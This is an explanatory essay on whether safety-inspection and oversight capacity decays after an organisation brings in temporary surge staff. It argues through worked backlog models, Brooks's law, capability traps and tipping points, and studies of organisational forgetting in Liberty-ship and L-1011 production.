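# Whether safety and oversight capacity decays after surge hiring of temporary staff

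## What surge staffing is and what it means for capacity to decay

Surge staffing means bringing in extra workers for a limited time, usually to clear a backlog. In safety work, the backlog consists of overdue inspections, maintenance jobs or equipment tests, and managers often resort to a surge after an accident or a regulator's warning has made the delay hard to defend. The extra workers clear some of the backlog and leave. The open questions are whether the overdue work then returns, whether skill leaves with the temporary workers, and whether the permanent staff end up weaker or stronger.

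A hypothetical chemical plant has 500 overdue inspections of valves, vessels and pipework. Another 100 fall due each month, and the plant's own inspectors complete 95. The managers hire contractors for a year, and the contractors complete 60 inspections a month. The plant's inspectors now spend part of each week showing the contractors round and checking their reports, so they complete only 80. Together the two groups complete 140 a month, 40 more than fall due, and after twelve months only 20 inspections are overdue. When the contractors leave, the plant's inspectors go back to completing 95 a month, and the backlog grows by five a month again.

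The plant's *backlog* is the stock of safety work that is due but not done at a given moment, here 500 inspections. The *inflow* is the work that newly falls due, here 100 inspections a month. *Closure capacity* is the amount of safety work that staff can complete properly in each period. It was 95 inspections a month before the contractors came, 140 with them, and 95 again after they left. The *permanent core* is the plant's own inspectors, who work there before, during and after the surge. The *training burden* is the time they lose to teaching newcomers and checking their work, here worth 15 inspections a month.

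The word "properly" matters in that definition. Maintworld's *Maintenance Debt*, a trade-press article, counts work that covered too little as part of the debt, along with work done late. If an inspector ticks off a vessel after a glance, the list gets shorter but the vessel still needs a proper inspection.

The permanent core is the people who stay and do the work, which is not quite the same group as the people on the payroll. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks the operators of nuclear sites to maintain a "core safety capability", meaning the knowledge, experience and resources that an operator needs in its own organisation to keep control of nuclear safety at all times. This definition leaves room for contractors who are embedded in the organisation for the long run.

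### What leaves with the people

Surges take four forms, and they differ in what the organisation loses when they end.

The plant's surge staff are contractors and agency workers. ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or person who supplies a product or service under a commercial contract, and who is neither a direct employee of the operator nor on secondment from its parent company. When their contracts end, these workers take their skills with them, along with what they learned about this plant, such as which valves stick and which drawings are wrong. Their reports may preserve some of that knowledge, and the plant may recover some by rehiring the contracting firm if the same people still work there.

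Fixed-term employees work under the plant's own supervisors and procedures. The plant is likely to train them more than it trains contractors, so it loses more when they leave. But it can offer the good ones permanent posts, which adds some of the surge staff to the core workforce.

Employees moved from other teams stay in the organisation when the surge ends, so the core can still consult them, but the team that lent them loses their work in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such move, in which the AI developer redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and set *exit criteria*, conditions that each team had to meet before it returned to its former work.

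Overtime adds working hours without changing who is on staff. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of improvement programmes in industry. They point out that a 20% longer working week might raise output by 20%, but only for as long as the overtime lasts. They also observed that staff who cannot work longer hours make time by cutting back on training and upkeep.

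Using contractors also takes up core staff's time. ONR expects an operator to have enough qualified and experienced people to do its own in-house work, write the specifications for contractors, supervise them on site, and review their finished work before accepting it. The regulator calls an organisation that can do this an "intelligent customer". A plant that has cut its core staff to pay for contractors may no longer employ anyone who can tell whether the contractors' inspections are any good.

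### Why a falling backlog does not show that capacity has grown

A backlog falls whenever staff finish work faster than new work arrives, whatever the reason. It can keep rising even after capacity increases, if new work still arrives faster than staff finish it.

People often struggle to work out how a total changes from what flows in and out. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. Nearly all could read off when the most people entered (96%) and when the most people left (95%), but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. A common error, made by 29%, was to think the store was fullest when arrivals most exceeded departures, though it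 went on filling for another five minutes. Simpler graphs, more familiar settings and better motivation did not remove the difficulty.

The plant's closure capacity stays at 140 throughout the surge and drops to 95 on the day the contractors leave. The corresponding mistake here is to conclude that the plant is getting better at inspecting because the list shrinks every month. Nor can anyone tell from the length of the list on the day the contractors leave that capacity has dropped.

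A backlog can also fall without any increase in inspections, for example if a production line shuts down and less work comes in, or if managers extend deadlines or strike items off as unnecessary. Conversely, the list of repairs can grow because core staff have become more skilled and find faults they used to miss.

Whether a surge needs to add lasting capacity depends on why the backlog arose. Suppose the 500 inspections fell overdue during a six-month closure of the site, and the core staff can otherwise keep up with the 100 that fall due each month. Then the contractors only need to clear the backlog. But if the backlog grew because the core staff complete five fewer inspections than fall due each month, that shortfall will remain after the contractors have cleared it.

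### Four things that "decay" may name

People who say capacity decayed after a surge may mean only that headcount returned to its old level, which happens by design when a surge ends on schedule. We can't tell whether that drop affects safety without knowing whether the smaller staff can keep up with the work.

They may mean that *the backlog reopened*, or began to grow again after the extra workers left. At the plant this happens slowly. Six months after the contractors leave, the list stands at 50, a tenth of its old length, and a reviewer would find little to object to. The list takes eight years to return to 500. A claim that a backlog "stayed down" is therefore of little use unless it includes the date when the backlog was measured.

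Or they may mean that *knowledge was lost*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* describes individuals' knowledge as always at risk and turnover as a danger to an organisation's memory. This kind of decay may not show in the backlog, at least for a while. The plant may still complete 95 inspections a month but miss more faults in each, because the one person who knew a vessel's repair history has gone. Researchers use the term *knowledge depreciation* for the measured rate at which an organisation loses the benefit of its past experience. But organisations can retain lessons as personnel change by encoding them in routines, as Levitt and March (1988) describe in a review of research on organisational learning. How much knowledge is lost when a surge worker leaves therefore depends partly on how much of it is already in checklists, records and procedures.

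In the most serious sense of decay, *the permanent core ends up weaker than before the surge*. Suppose two experienced inspectors resign to join the contracting firm, and a year of supervision has crowded out the training of their juniors, so the core now completes 85 inspections a month. The backlog then grows by 15 a month and is back at 500 in under three years. About four and a half years after the contractors left, the overdue list is longer than it would have been without the surge. On the numbers used here, this is the only one of the four outcomes in which that can happen.

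Repenning and Sterman describe a mechanism that could cause such decay, which they call the *capability trap*. Urgent work crowds out the maintenance and training that would have reduced it, so more urgent work arrives and crowds out still more. The trap is hard to see from inside because supervisors who put off maintenance first get what they call a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs, and the breakdowns come later. Their cases concern pressure on permanent employees, not the use of temporary ones. A surge could plausibly set off the same cycle, but that claim needs its own evidence.

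### Temporary, lasting or conditional

One argument for expecting the gain from a surge to be temporary is that the extra hours end when the temporary workers leave. The inflow of work and the core staff are unchanged, so the backlog should return to its earlier trend. Even where the surge did improve something, the improvement needs upkeep. In Repenning and Sterman's account, capability erodes as machines age and procedures go out of date, unless someone spends time maintaining it.

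The argument for a lasting gain is that neglected work creates more work. Unmaintained equipment breaks down, and every breakdown takes people away from planned rounds. If temporary staff clear the backlog, the core staff recover that time. They can spend it on training or on removing the causes of recurring faults, which permanently reduces the need for repairs. This reverses the cycle behind the capability trap. Repenning and Sterman found firms where this happened, typically because leaders deliberately put the time saved by one improvement into the next, but they note that such firms were the exception among those they studied.

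Both sides may also be right about different organisations. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) simulates a firm that designs a new product every year and divides its staff between finishing this year's product and planning the next. Raising the workload by 20% for one year lowered quality temporarily, but raising it by 25% for one year lowered quality permanently. Late repairs to one product took so much time from planning the next that the next needed even more repairs, and this repeated with each new product. The busier the staff were to begin with, the smaller the increase in workload needed to cause a permanent decline.

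Those percentages come from a simulation of a product developer and shouldn't be applied to a chemical plant. If the model is roughly right, though, it is also true of other organisations that the same disturbance can have no lasting effect on one and permanently damage another. A surge might help or harm, because it relieves core staff of overdue work but also gives them more people to supervise.

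"It depends" is a useful answer only if someone can say in advance what it depends on. The obvious candidates are whether the core staff can keep up with incoming work on their own, how much spare capacity they have while they train and check newcomers, whether the surge removes the causes of overdue work or only clears the backlog, and whether some of the extra workers stay. Exit criteria are another candidate, since a surge that ends when the money runs out may end before any of the other conditions is met. If these conditions don't distinguish the surges whose gains lasted from the surges that failed, the conditional answer would be no better supported than the other two.

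### What a good test needs

Telling the answers apart requires counts from before, during and after the surge. These need to cover new items coming in, items completed, and items completed by permanent staff, as well as the length of the overdue list. The separate count for permanent staff matters because the contractors' output can mask a weakened permanent core for as long as they are on site. At a plant like the one above, counting has to continue for years after the surge, since six months would have shown almost nothing.

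Measuring decay requires the same definition of overdue work throughout. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, publishes several measures of unfinished maintenance. In 2024, the backlog of preventive maintenance was level with the year before, and corrective work past its deadline was roughly unchanged, but corrective work identified and not done by the end of the year rose by about 8.5% in hours. An operator that used one of these measures before a surge and another after it could find growth or stability even if nothing had changed on the installation.

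A comparison with similar organisations that had no surge is the hardest evidence to get, and a case from road safety shows clearly why it is needed. In December 1955, after 324 people had died on Connecticut's roads in a year, the governor ordered that every driver convicted of speeding should lose their licence for at least thirty days. Deaths fell by 12.3% to 284 in 1956, and the governor declared the programme worthwhile. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross set the two figures in a series running from 1951 to 1959. Deaths peaked in 1955, and the fall after the crackdown was less than half the size of the rise just before it. Deaths would probably have fallen after such a bad year whatever the governor did, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Campbell and Ross argue that the high figure for 1955 plausibly led to the crackdown, which makes it much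 less likely that the crackdown caused the later fall.

Surges have the same weakness, because managers call for extra staff when things are at their worst. The problem affects the backlog less, since overdue inspections remain overdue until someone does them. But breakdowns, accidents and new urgent repairs can fall after a bad period even without extra staff. A plant that hires contractors after its worst winter in a decade will probably have fewer burst pipes the next year with or without them.

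Crises also change much besides staffing. A plant that hires contractors after an explosion may well replace its manager, buy new equipment and face a stricter regulator in the same year, so attributing the whole before-and-after difference to the contractors would be a mistake. Record-keeping often changes too. Campbell and Ross mention that recorded suicides in Prussia jumped by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over counting them from the local police. A surge crew that begins by walking the site and logging every late item will produce a similar jump in the number of recorded late items.

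Comparison with other plants would help to sort this out, but it is hard to find a plant with an equally bad backlog and no surge, because the pressure that made one operator hire will usually have made the others act too. Campbell and Ross contrast the crackdown with a tornado, whose effects one can study with some confidence because the town's earlier condition did not cause it. Surge hiring is like the crackdown in this respect, since operators hire in response to a backlog.

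## What models of backlogs and training predict

When there is no comparable site without a surge, a reviewer can use a model's prediction as a partial substitute. A backlog model calculates the size of the backlog from assumptions about staff and incoming work. The reviewer can compare the result with the records, though this comparison can't establish that the assumptions are true of a particular plant.

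### The backlog equation

Every such model starts from the same bookkeeping:

*change in backlog = inflow − closure capacity*

Suppose a plant has 600 overdue items, another 100 fall due each month, and the permanent staff close 90 a month. Managers bring in surge staff who close another 60 a month. Together the two groups close 150 a month, so the backlog shrinks by 50 a month and is gone after twelve months. Once the surge staff leave, the backlog grows by 10 a month and is back at 600 after another 60 months.

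Without the surge, the list would have had 720 items on the day the surge staff left and 1,320 five years later. The surge leaves the plant 720 items better off on both dates because the surge staff closed that many.

But the list still grows by ten items a month. After 600 items are cleared, it therefore returns to its old length in 600 divided by its monthly growth, in months. If it grew by two items a month, the relief would last 25 years, which most people would accept as permanent. If it grew by 30 a month, the relief would last 20 months.

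Suppose the surge staff are six people who each close ten items a month. If the plant keeps one of them after the year ends, the core closes 100 a month and the list stays empty. If the plant had hired only that one person at the start, the list would have stayed at 600 indefinitely. The plant therefore needs the surge to clear the list and the permanent post to stop it from growing again.

### What newcomers cost the core

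The calculation so far assumes that surge staff take up none of the core staff's time. Suppose instead that teaching them and checking their work means the core closes nine fewer items a month, or 81. The two groups together then close 141 items a month, and the backlog shrinks by 41 a month, leaving 108 items after twelve months.

If the core returns to closing 90 items a month, the backlog takes 49 months to grow back to 600. If the core settles at 80, it takes about 25. The training burden has shortened the relief by 11 months, and the lasting loss of ten items a month has cut about another 24. A heavy training burden for a year therefore does much less harm to a plant than a permanent, slight weakening of the core.

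Frederick Brooks, who took charge of IBM's OS/360 operating system in 1964, concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is now known as Brooks's law. *Sociology in Software Engineering* (Caulfield, Kohli and Maj, 2004) explains why. Newcomers have to learn about the project, and often only the existing developers can teach them, which takes those developers away from their own work. A larger team also spends more time on coordination. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so a team that grows from eight to twelve goes from 28 pairs to 66.

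*Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) cites a British study in which about half the managers of projects running more than 30% over schedule or budget had tried adding people.

They are not always wrong to do so. The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) treats training as an investment that yields a return once newcomers start to produce, and on that view the outcome depends on how much time is left. Suppose a new inspector closes nothing for two months and takes up core staff time worth six items a month, then works unaided and closes ten a month. After two months the plant is 12 items behind where it would have been without the newcomer. In general, a newcomer who reduces the core staff's output by *h* items a month for *m* months and then closes *w* a month breaks even *m*(1 + *h*/*w*) months after starting, which is 3.2 months here. A three-month contract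 would therefore leave the plant two items behind, and a one-year contract would leave it 88 ahead.

This explains how adding a worker can raise the cost of a project without delaying it. The employer always pays for the newcomer's time and for the teaching, but the finishing date slips only if the newcomer has taken up more work than they have done by the time the project ends. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* quotes a simulation finding that late additions always raise the cost but do not always cause delay. The break-even sum also shows why rotation is expensive. If a contracting firm swaps its people every three months, each replacement has to be taught from the start and leaves before the plant gets back more work than it put in.

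Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a much fuller model of these effects. They combined interviews with software project managers in five organisations with published findings to build a simulation with more than 100 causal links. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* describes its structure. New staff complete half a task a day and experienced staff complete one, but experienced staff lose working time to training. Managers in the simulation also limit new hires to keep the workforce within the size they believe their experienced staff can handle. In the version described there, people exhausted by long overtime leave at up to nine times the normal rate, so experienced staff who work late to supervise temporary hires may leave when they would otherwise have stayed.

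In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (1989), Abdel-Hamid used the simulation to estimate that the rates at which people leave, arrive and get up to speed can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%.

Caulfield and colleagues tested Brooks's law directly in a smaller simulation. Eight developers work on a project that standard estimating methods would put at 12 months but that takes just over 24. In the eighth month the manager notices the delay and decides to hire four more people, who arrive in the tenth. If people were interchangeable, the four hires would cut the remaining fourteen months to a little over nine. In the simulation, the project finishes only slightly earlier, and doubling the workforce gains just one more month. Caulfield and colleagues conclude that late additions may not make a project later but will help little. The project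 and its staff are invented, so the simulation shows how strong the drag can be under plausible assumptions but doesn't measure how strong it usually is.

Some critics think Brooks's law is overstated even for software. Communications of the ACM (2019) accepts that 36 developers cannot finish in a month what three would finish in a year, but argues that this obvious point does not show that adding people delays a late project.

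There is more reason to doubt it for inspections. Two inspectors can check two valves without discussing them, whereas two programmers often have to agree on how their pieces of code will fit together. Inspectors should therefore spend less time coordinating, and an extra inspector should add more than an extra programmer. Checking the newcomers' work may go on for longer, though. A software team can stop supervising a newcomer who has learned the job, but the operator of a hazardous plant has to review contractors' work for as long as they are on site. The example above therefore subtracts nine items a month from the core staff's output for the whole year.

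Managers can reduce the burden of training by teaching less, and they have good reason to do so with temporary staff. *Training and Turnover in Organizations* (Glance, Hogg and Huberman, 1994) models an industry in which each firm decides whether to train its workers. A trained worker's output rises steadily over time, but a worker who changes firms keeps only part of the gain. The longer its workers stay, the more reason a firm has to train them. By this reasoning, a firm has little reason to train a contractor who will soon work for a competitor. If a surge seems to place little burden on the core staff, it may be because nobody taught the newcomers much, which will lead to missed faults later.

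### How a surge could start or end a capability trap

In the first example, the core's output fell from 90 items a month to 80 for no stated reason. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap is one possible explanation. They treat capability as a stock, like the backlog, that grows with training and improvement and shrinks without upkeep. An organisation's output depends on both the hours its people work and the capability they draw on in those hours.

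Suppose a core staff that can close 90 items a month loses 1% of its remaining capacity in each month it does no training or upkeep. After a year of supervising contractors and doing neither, it can close 80 a month. The 1% is invented, and measured rates of knowledge loss, covered in the next section, vary widely. But a loss too small to notice from month to month can account for the drop.

Organisations fall into the trap because skipping training works at first. When Repenning and Sterman simulated an organisation that shifts effort from improvement to production, output rose, then fell below its starting level. Shifting effort the other way caused a dip followed by a lasting gain. They estimated that improvement work takes a few months to show results for simple processes, such as the yield of a machine shop, and several years for complex ones, such as product development. If skill also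 declines slowly, a plant could finish a surge, publish its results and disband the review team before the damage appears.

Managers are also likely to misread the effect of pressure. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who pressures each employee to do six more hours of productive work a week. The employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three.

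A manager can make a similar mistake during a surge by crediting the contractors with the whole reduction of 41 items a month. Part of it could have come from inspectors who kept up by no longer coaching their juniors, and the monthly figures would not show this.

Extra staff could also get a plant out of the trap. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry leaders, yet its equipment ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this to cost cuts after the 1973 oil crisis. Mechanics had to repair broken equipment whatever the budget, so the cuts fell on planned maintenance. More equipment then broke, which pulled more mechanics off planned work.

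To escape a cycle of breakdowns and urgent repairs, staff must do planned maintenance while still repairing everything that breaks, so costs rise before they fall. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which adopted the same maintenance programme as Du Pont in 1994, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. A surge is one way to get through the early period, since temporary staff can take over urgent repairs while permanent staff do the maintenance that prevents them.

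The results at Du Pont fit the theory. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Repenning and Sterman do not explain why some plants adopted the programme and others did not, and the most enthusiastic managers may have signed up first. The programme was also a workshop, built around a simulation game that showed staff how skipping maintenance causes problems later, rather than a supply of temporary labour. These cases are decent evidence that a trap exists and that plants can leave it, but they provide little evidence on whether a surge would be enough to get them out.

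One member of the Du Pont team expected managers to take people off the effort as soon as breakdowns fell, after which breakdowns would rise again. Company-wide cuts later reduced the workforce and limited the programme's expansion, but Repenning and Sterman give no figures for breakdowns after the cuts.

### Tipping points

A capability trap can develop gradually, from any starting point. The model by Repenning and colleagues adds a threshold, below which a firm completes less of its planning each year. Their simulated firm plans next year's product while finishing this year's, and the share of planning that staff complete one year determines how much they can complete the next. A firm that completes 60% of its planning manages about 75% the next year and nearly all of it the year after. A firm that completes 40% manages about 25% the next year and eventually none. So if two firms have the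 same staff, products and workload, a slightly worse year at one can leave it doing no planning while the other does nearly all of it.

The *tipping point* lies between those two starting points, where the firm would do exactly as much planning next year as this year. Planning improves from year to year if the firm is above that point, but if it falls below, it slides into the cycle of late repairs, and going back to the old workload does not help. *Why Good Projects Go Bad* (Taylor, Ford and Johnson, 2005) applies the idea to a single project, which can tip when rework starts to overwhelm progress.

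Repenning and colleagues warn overloaded firms against introducing new tools. People need time to learn a new tool, so it lowers output before it raises it, and the temporary loss can push the firm past its tipping point. The researchers do not simulate temporary staff, but newcomers who need teaching could have the same effect, and the article's remedies would apply too. It recommends keeping a reserve of unassigned people, and changing the plan when a project runs into trouble instead of hoping that everyone will catch up. For example, a plant about to receive sixty contractors could first cancel some of its inspectors' other work to leave them time for supervision.

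### When a temporary surge has a lasting effect

A safety backlog has a tipping point of its own if overdue items create further work. A pump that misses its service may fail and damage the pipework around it, and the plant then has several jobs instead of one. Suppose the monthly inflow is

*inflow = 60 + 0.05 × backlog*

so that 60 items fall due whatever happens, and every 20 overdue items generate one more each month. A core that closes 90 keeps exactly level with a backlog of 600, since 60 plus 5% of 600 is 90. With fewer than 600 items overdue it gains on the list, and with more it falls behind.

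At 700 the inflow is 95, and the list grows by five in the first month and slightly faster in each month after that. Without a surge, it passes 1,100 within three years. If a surge cuts the list to 500 without harming the core, the inflow drops to 85. The core then closes five more than come in, and this margin widens as the list shrinks, so the core clears the rest by itself in about three years. The temporary surge has a permanent effect here without adding to the permanent staff or making them better at their jobs.

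The surge can be quite short. The surge staff in the earlier example close 60 items a month but reduce the core staff's closures by nine. Starting from a backlog of 700, they bring it down to about 550 in three months, after which the core staff can clear the rest alone. If the surge staff leave after two months, the backlog is just over 600 and starts growing again. It grows by only a few items in the first year, because inflow and closure capacity are almost equal near the tipping point. A manager who saw the backlog hold steady for a year could not tell which side of the tipping point the plant was on.

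This is a strong reason to end a surge based on the state of the work rather than on a set date. It is also a reason to leave a margin, because nobody will know the follow-on rate exactly. If each month's new items equal 6% of the overdue items instead of 5%, the tipping point is 500, and a surge that stopped at 550 would end too soon.

The same surge fails if it weakens the core staff. If they close only 80 items a month, the tipping point falls to 400. The surge cuts the backlog from 700 to 500, but a backlog of 500 brings in 85 new items a month, so it immediately starts growing again and returns to 700 after about 22 months.

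In general, the tipping point is the core's monthly capacity minus the unavoidable inflow, divided by the follow-on rate. At a rate of 5%, each item of monthly capacity that the core loses lowers the tipping point by 20 items. If a surge clears 200 items but reduces the core's capacity by ten items a month, the backlog and the tipping point both fall by 200, and the plant is still 100 items above the tipping point. Managers could use the same formula to work out how much capacity the core can lose before the gain disappears. With 500 items left, the core's capacity can fall to 85 items a month.

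Managers can reverse some of that damage if they act soon enough. With a core that closes 80, the list takes about 14 months to grow from 500 to 600. If the plant restores the core to closing 90 within that time, the core can still clear the list without help. After that, the plant needs another surge or a core that closes more than 90.

### What the models assume and what to measure

These examples treat every item as equal, which makes surges look more effective than they are. Contractors paid by the job have an incentive to do the quick ones first. They might clear 200 easy inspections whose delay would never have led to a breakdown, and leave the corroded pipework to the core staff. The list would then be 200 items shorter, but inflow would hardly fall. The straight 5% rule also can't hold forever, since a pump that has already failed won't fail again because its service is another month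 late.

The examples also don't allow for bad work. Caulfield and colleagues assume that 10% of completed work needs redoing. If that were true of the surge staff in the first example, 72 of their 720 items would need redoing, possibly after those staff had left.

The first example also assumes, for convenience, that inflow is constant, and the emptied list takes 60 months to return to 600 items. If inflow instead rose by one item each month after the surge staff left, the list would take about 26 months to return to that level. This difference matters for AI developers because they face a growing amount of testing.

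People now apply the idea of a capability trap to more settings than the evidence behind it covers. The theory came from Repenning and Sterman's *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a study of one firm's attempt to improve two of its processes. Their 2001 article drew on more cases, and *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract, suggests that the same cycle lay behind the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. That is plausible, but a budget that was too small from the start could also have led to neglected maintenance and then disaster, without any vicious cycle. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to find out whether urgent work grew and took time from upkeep.

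The Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulation has been tested more than most. After it was completed, researchers ran five case studies, all in organisations that had played no part in building it. These support using it for software projects, where the work ends on delivery. Inspections keep falling due, so a model of them needs to describe what happens after the extra staff leave.

The best way for a plant to tell which model fits is to measure how inflow responds to the backlog. If follow-on work is as common as in the example above, inflow should fall from 95 a month to 85 when the list falls from 700 to 500. If inflow stays the same, clearing the list gives only temporary relief. If items arise at random, a count of around 90 a month will vary by nine or ten through chance alone, so it would take seven or eight months of counts at each level for a drop of ten to stand out. A plant can get an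 answer sooner by recording the cause of each new job. If repairs keep turning up on equipment whose inspection was overdue, the follow-on rate is not zero.

Counts of the core's own output need a quality check, such as reinspecting a random sample of closed items. During the surge, inspectors' timesheets could show the hours spent teaching and checking contractors. They should also show the hours spent training the core's own juniors, because the capability trap predicts that this training will be cut first. A core that lost nine items a month to supervision but kept up its training should return to 90 items a month when the contractors leave. If it stopped training, its output may then fall towards 80, at a rate that depends on how quickly people and organisations lose what they have learned.

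## Statistical studies of turnover, temporary staff and inspector experience

Economists infer an organisation's loss of knowledge from production records, because nobody can observe that knowledge directly. They assume that a firm gets faster with practice, look for periods in which it got slower, and work out how much of its accumulated experience it must have lost to explain the difference. The best-known records come from American shipyards and aircraft factories.

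### How economists measure knowledge loss

*Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's study of aircraft production, traces the *learning curve* to T. P. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to expect labour per plane to fall by 20% with every doubling of total output. If the tenth plane takes 100,000 hours, the twentieth takes 80,000 and the fortieth 64,000. The original curve gives a plane built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month, so it doesn't allow for a factory getting worse at its job.

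To allow for forgetting, economists let old experience fade:

*experience this month = r × experience last month + last month's output*

Here *r* is the share of experience that the firm retains from one month to the next. If *r* is 1, the firm forgets nothing and the original learning curve applies. If *r* is 0.96, the firm loses 4% of its experience each month, so a factory that builds nothing for a year keeps 61% of it (0.96¹²).

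The equation doesn't identify why experience was lost. Workers may have left, lost skills they weren't using, or moved to unfamiliar jobs. Anything else that slows production and is missing from the data will also look like forgetting, and most disputes over the estimates are about this problem.

### Liberty ships

American yards built Liberty ships, a type of cargo ship, in great numbers during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes the researcher César Hidalgo's summary of what economists have concluded from the yards' records. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that the yards lost about 15 to 25% of their knowledge a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have 3 to 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

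Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the National Archives and found rates of knowledge loss "much smaller than previously reported". Hidalgo puts them at 3 to 6% a month, which would leave a yard with between 48% and 69% of its knowledge after a year. His statement that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year is true only at the upper end of that range, since at 3% a month it would take nearly two years. Thompson wrote that the true rate may well be zero.

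One reason for the gap is that Thompson could use the archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches from a ship it has built fifty times to an unfamiliar type will need more hours for the new one. If the data don't distinguish between the two types, the extra hours can be mistaken for forgetting.

The yards may also have learned less than their output suggests. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. Output per worker rose substantially, but capital per worker also rose and the ships got worse, as measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew. Some of the apparent learning was therefore due to better equipment and some to poorer work. Estimates of forgetting based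 on an inflated learning curve can't be very reliable.

### Lockheed's airliners

Benkard had better data, including Lockheed's direct labour hours for individual L-1011 airliners. Lockheed built 250 of these planes between 1970 and 1984, and the records were complete for 238. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year with airline demand, which helped because forgetting is easiest to detect when production is uneven.

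The original learning curve fits the first 112 planes well, with labour per plane falling by about 30% for each doubling of output. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980. The original curve does not fit this rise because it only allows hours to fall as output grows.

Once Benkard allowed experience to fade, the model fitted both halves of the record. The change explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the original curve had not. The estimated loss of experience was 4% a month.

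Benkard also had to account for a change of product. From 1978 Lockheed built a version with a shorter fuselage. Only about 70% of the experience from the older models carried over to it, so the first plane of the new type needed about 25% more labour than an older model would have. When Benkard assumed that all the experience carried over, the estimated loss of experience rose from 4% to 4.8% a month. Ignoring a change of product can therefore inflate the estimate of forgetting, though here the effect was modest.

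| Estimate | Loss per month | Knowledge left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 14–3% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, on Hidalgo's figures | 3–6% | 69–48% |
| Benkard, L-1011, allowing for the new model | 4% | 61% |
| Benkard, L-1011, ignoring the new model | 4.8% | 55% |

Other explanations for the rising hours fit the evidence less well. Hours per plane peaked when output was near its second high. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll through the slump, they should have peaked when output was lowest. A strike at the end of 1977 came when the factory was building very little, and adding it to the model made little difference.

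Benkard suspected that turnover was to blame, made worse by an unusual union contract. When a job opened up, Lockheed had to fill it internally if it could, then do the same for the job this left vacant, and so on down the ranks. During layoffs, senior workers could take junior workers' jobs. A single opening could move as many as ten people. A company can therefore lose know-how without losing many staff, because people who change jobs within it have to learn again. Surges that borrow employees from other teams could have the same effect. But the production data couldn't separate the effects of these moves from those of departures or of skills fading with disuse, so the contract is a plausible cause, but nobody measured its effect.

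### The case against large losses

Two of Benkard's critics had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, which built a competing airliner. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that missing variables can produce large but spurious estimates of forgetting. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how they tested this on McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 and on the L-1011.

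The economists first looked at costs around strikes. At both companies, costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had filled in on the production line during the strikes, and the economists thought they preserved the organisation's knowledge while the strikers' skills faded a little.

They then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft can disrupt production because an airline may insist on taking a replacement part from an unfinished plane. For the MD-80, these disruptions explained the period of high costs as output grew, so the model did not need to include forgetting. For the L-1011, forgetting still helped explain costs, but much less than before.

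The evidence on Lockheed is weaker than the evidence on the MD-80. Kleiner and colleagues had no company records of Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a substitute measure. Benkard had considered a shortage of materials as a cause and rejected it, but also lacked the company's records and had very little data on materials.

The evidence from strikes also covers a narrower case than surges, because most strikers return to the same jobs within months. It is good evidence that an interruption does little harm if the workforce stays intact, and it suggests that a core team lent elsewhere for a short time could resume its work where it stopped. It doesn't show what happens when the people who learned the work never return.

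Watkins's *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies* re-examined data on land-based weapon systems, did not confirm that knowledge depreciates, and advised managers to keep using the ordinary learning curve. This result counts less against forgetting than it seems to, because military contracts tend to keep production steady, and Benkard points out that steady production hides forgetting. The same figures could come from a factory that learns at 20% and forgets nothing or from one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%. The two factories' figures would begin to differ only when output drops and recovers.

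A loss of 15 to 25% a month is hard to defend now that a researcher with better records has found a much lower figure for the same yards. A loss of a few per cent a month is plausible where work is intricate, production stops and starts, and people change jobs often. Where the same people keep doing the same work, the loss could be close to zero.

### What a loss of 4% a month would do to a team of inspectors

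Losing 39% of its experience does not cost a firm 39% of its output. Benkard's estimates imply that

*hours per plane = A × experience*<sup>−0.63</sup>

where *A* is a constant. With 61% of its experience left, the firm needs about 36% more hours for each plane, so output per hour falls by about a quarter.

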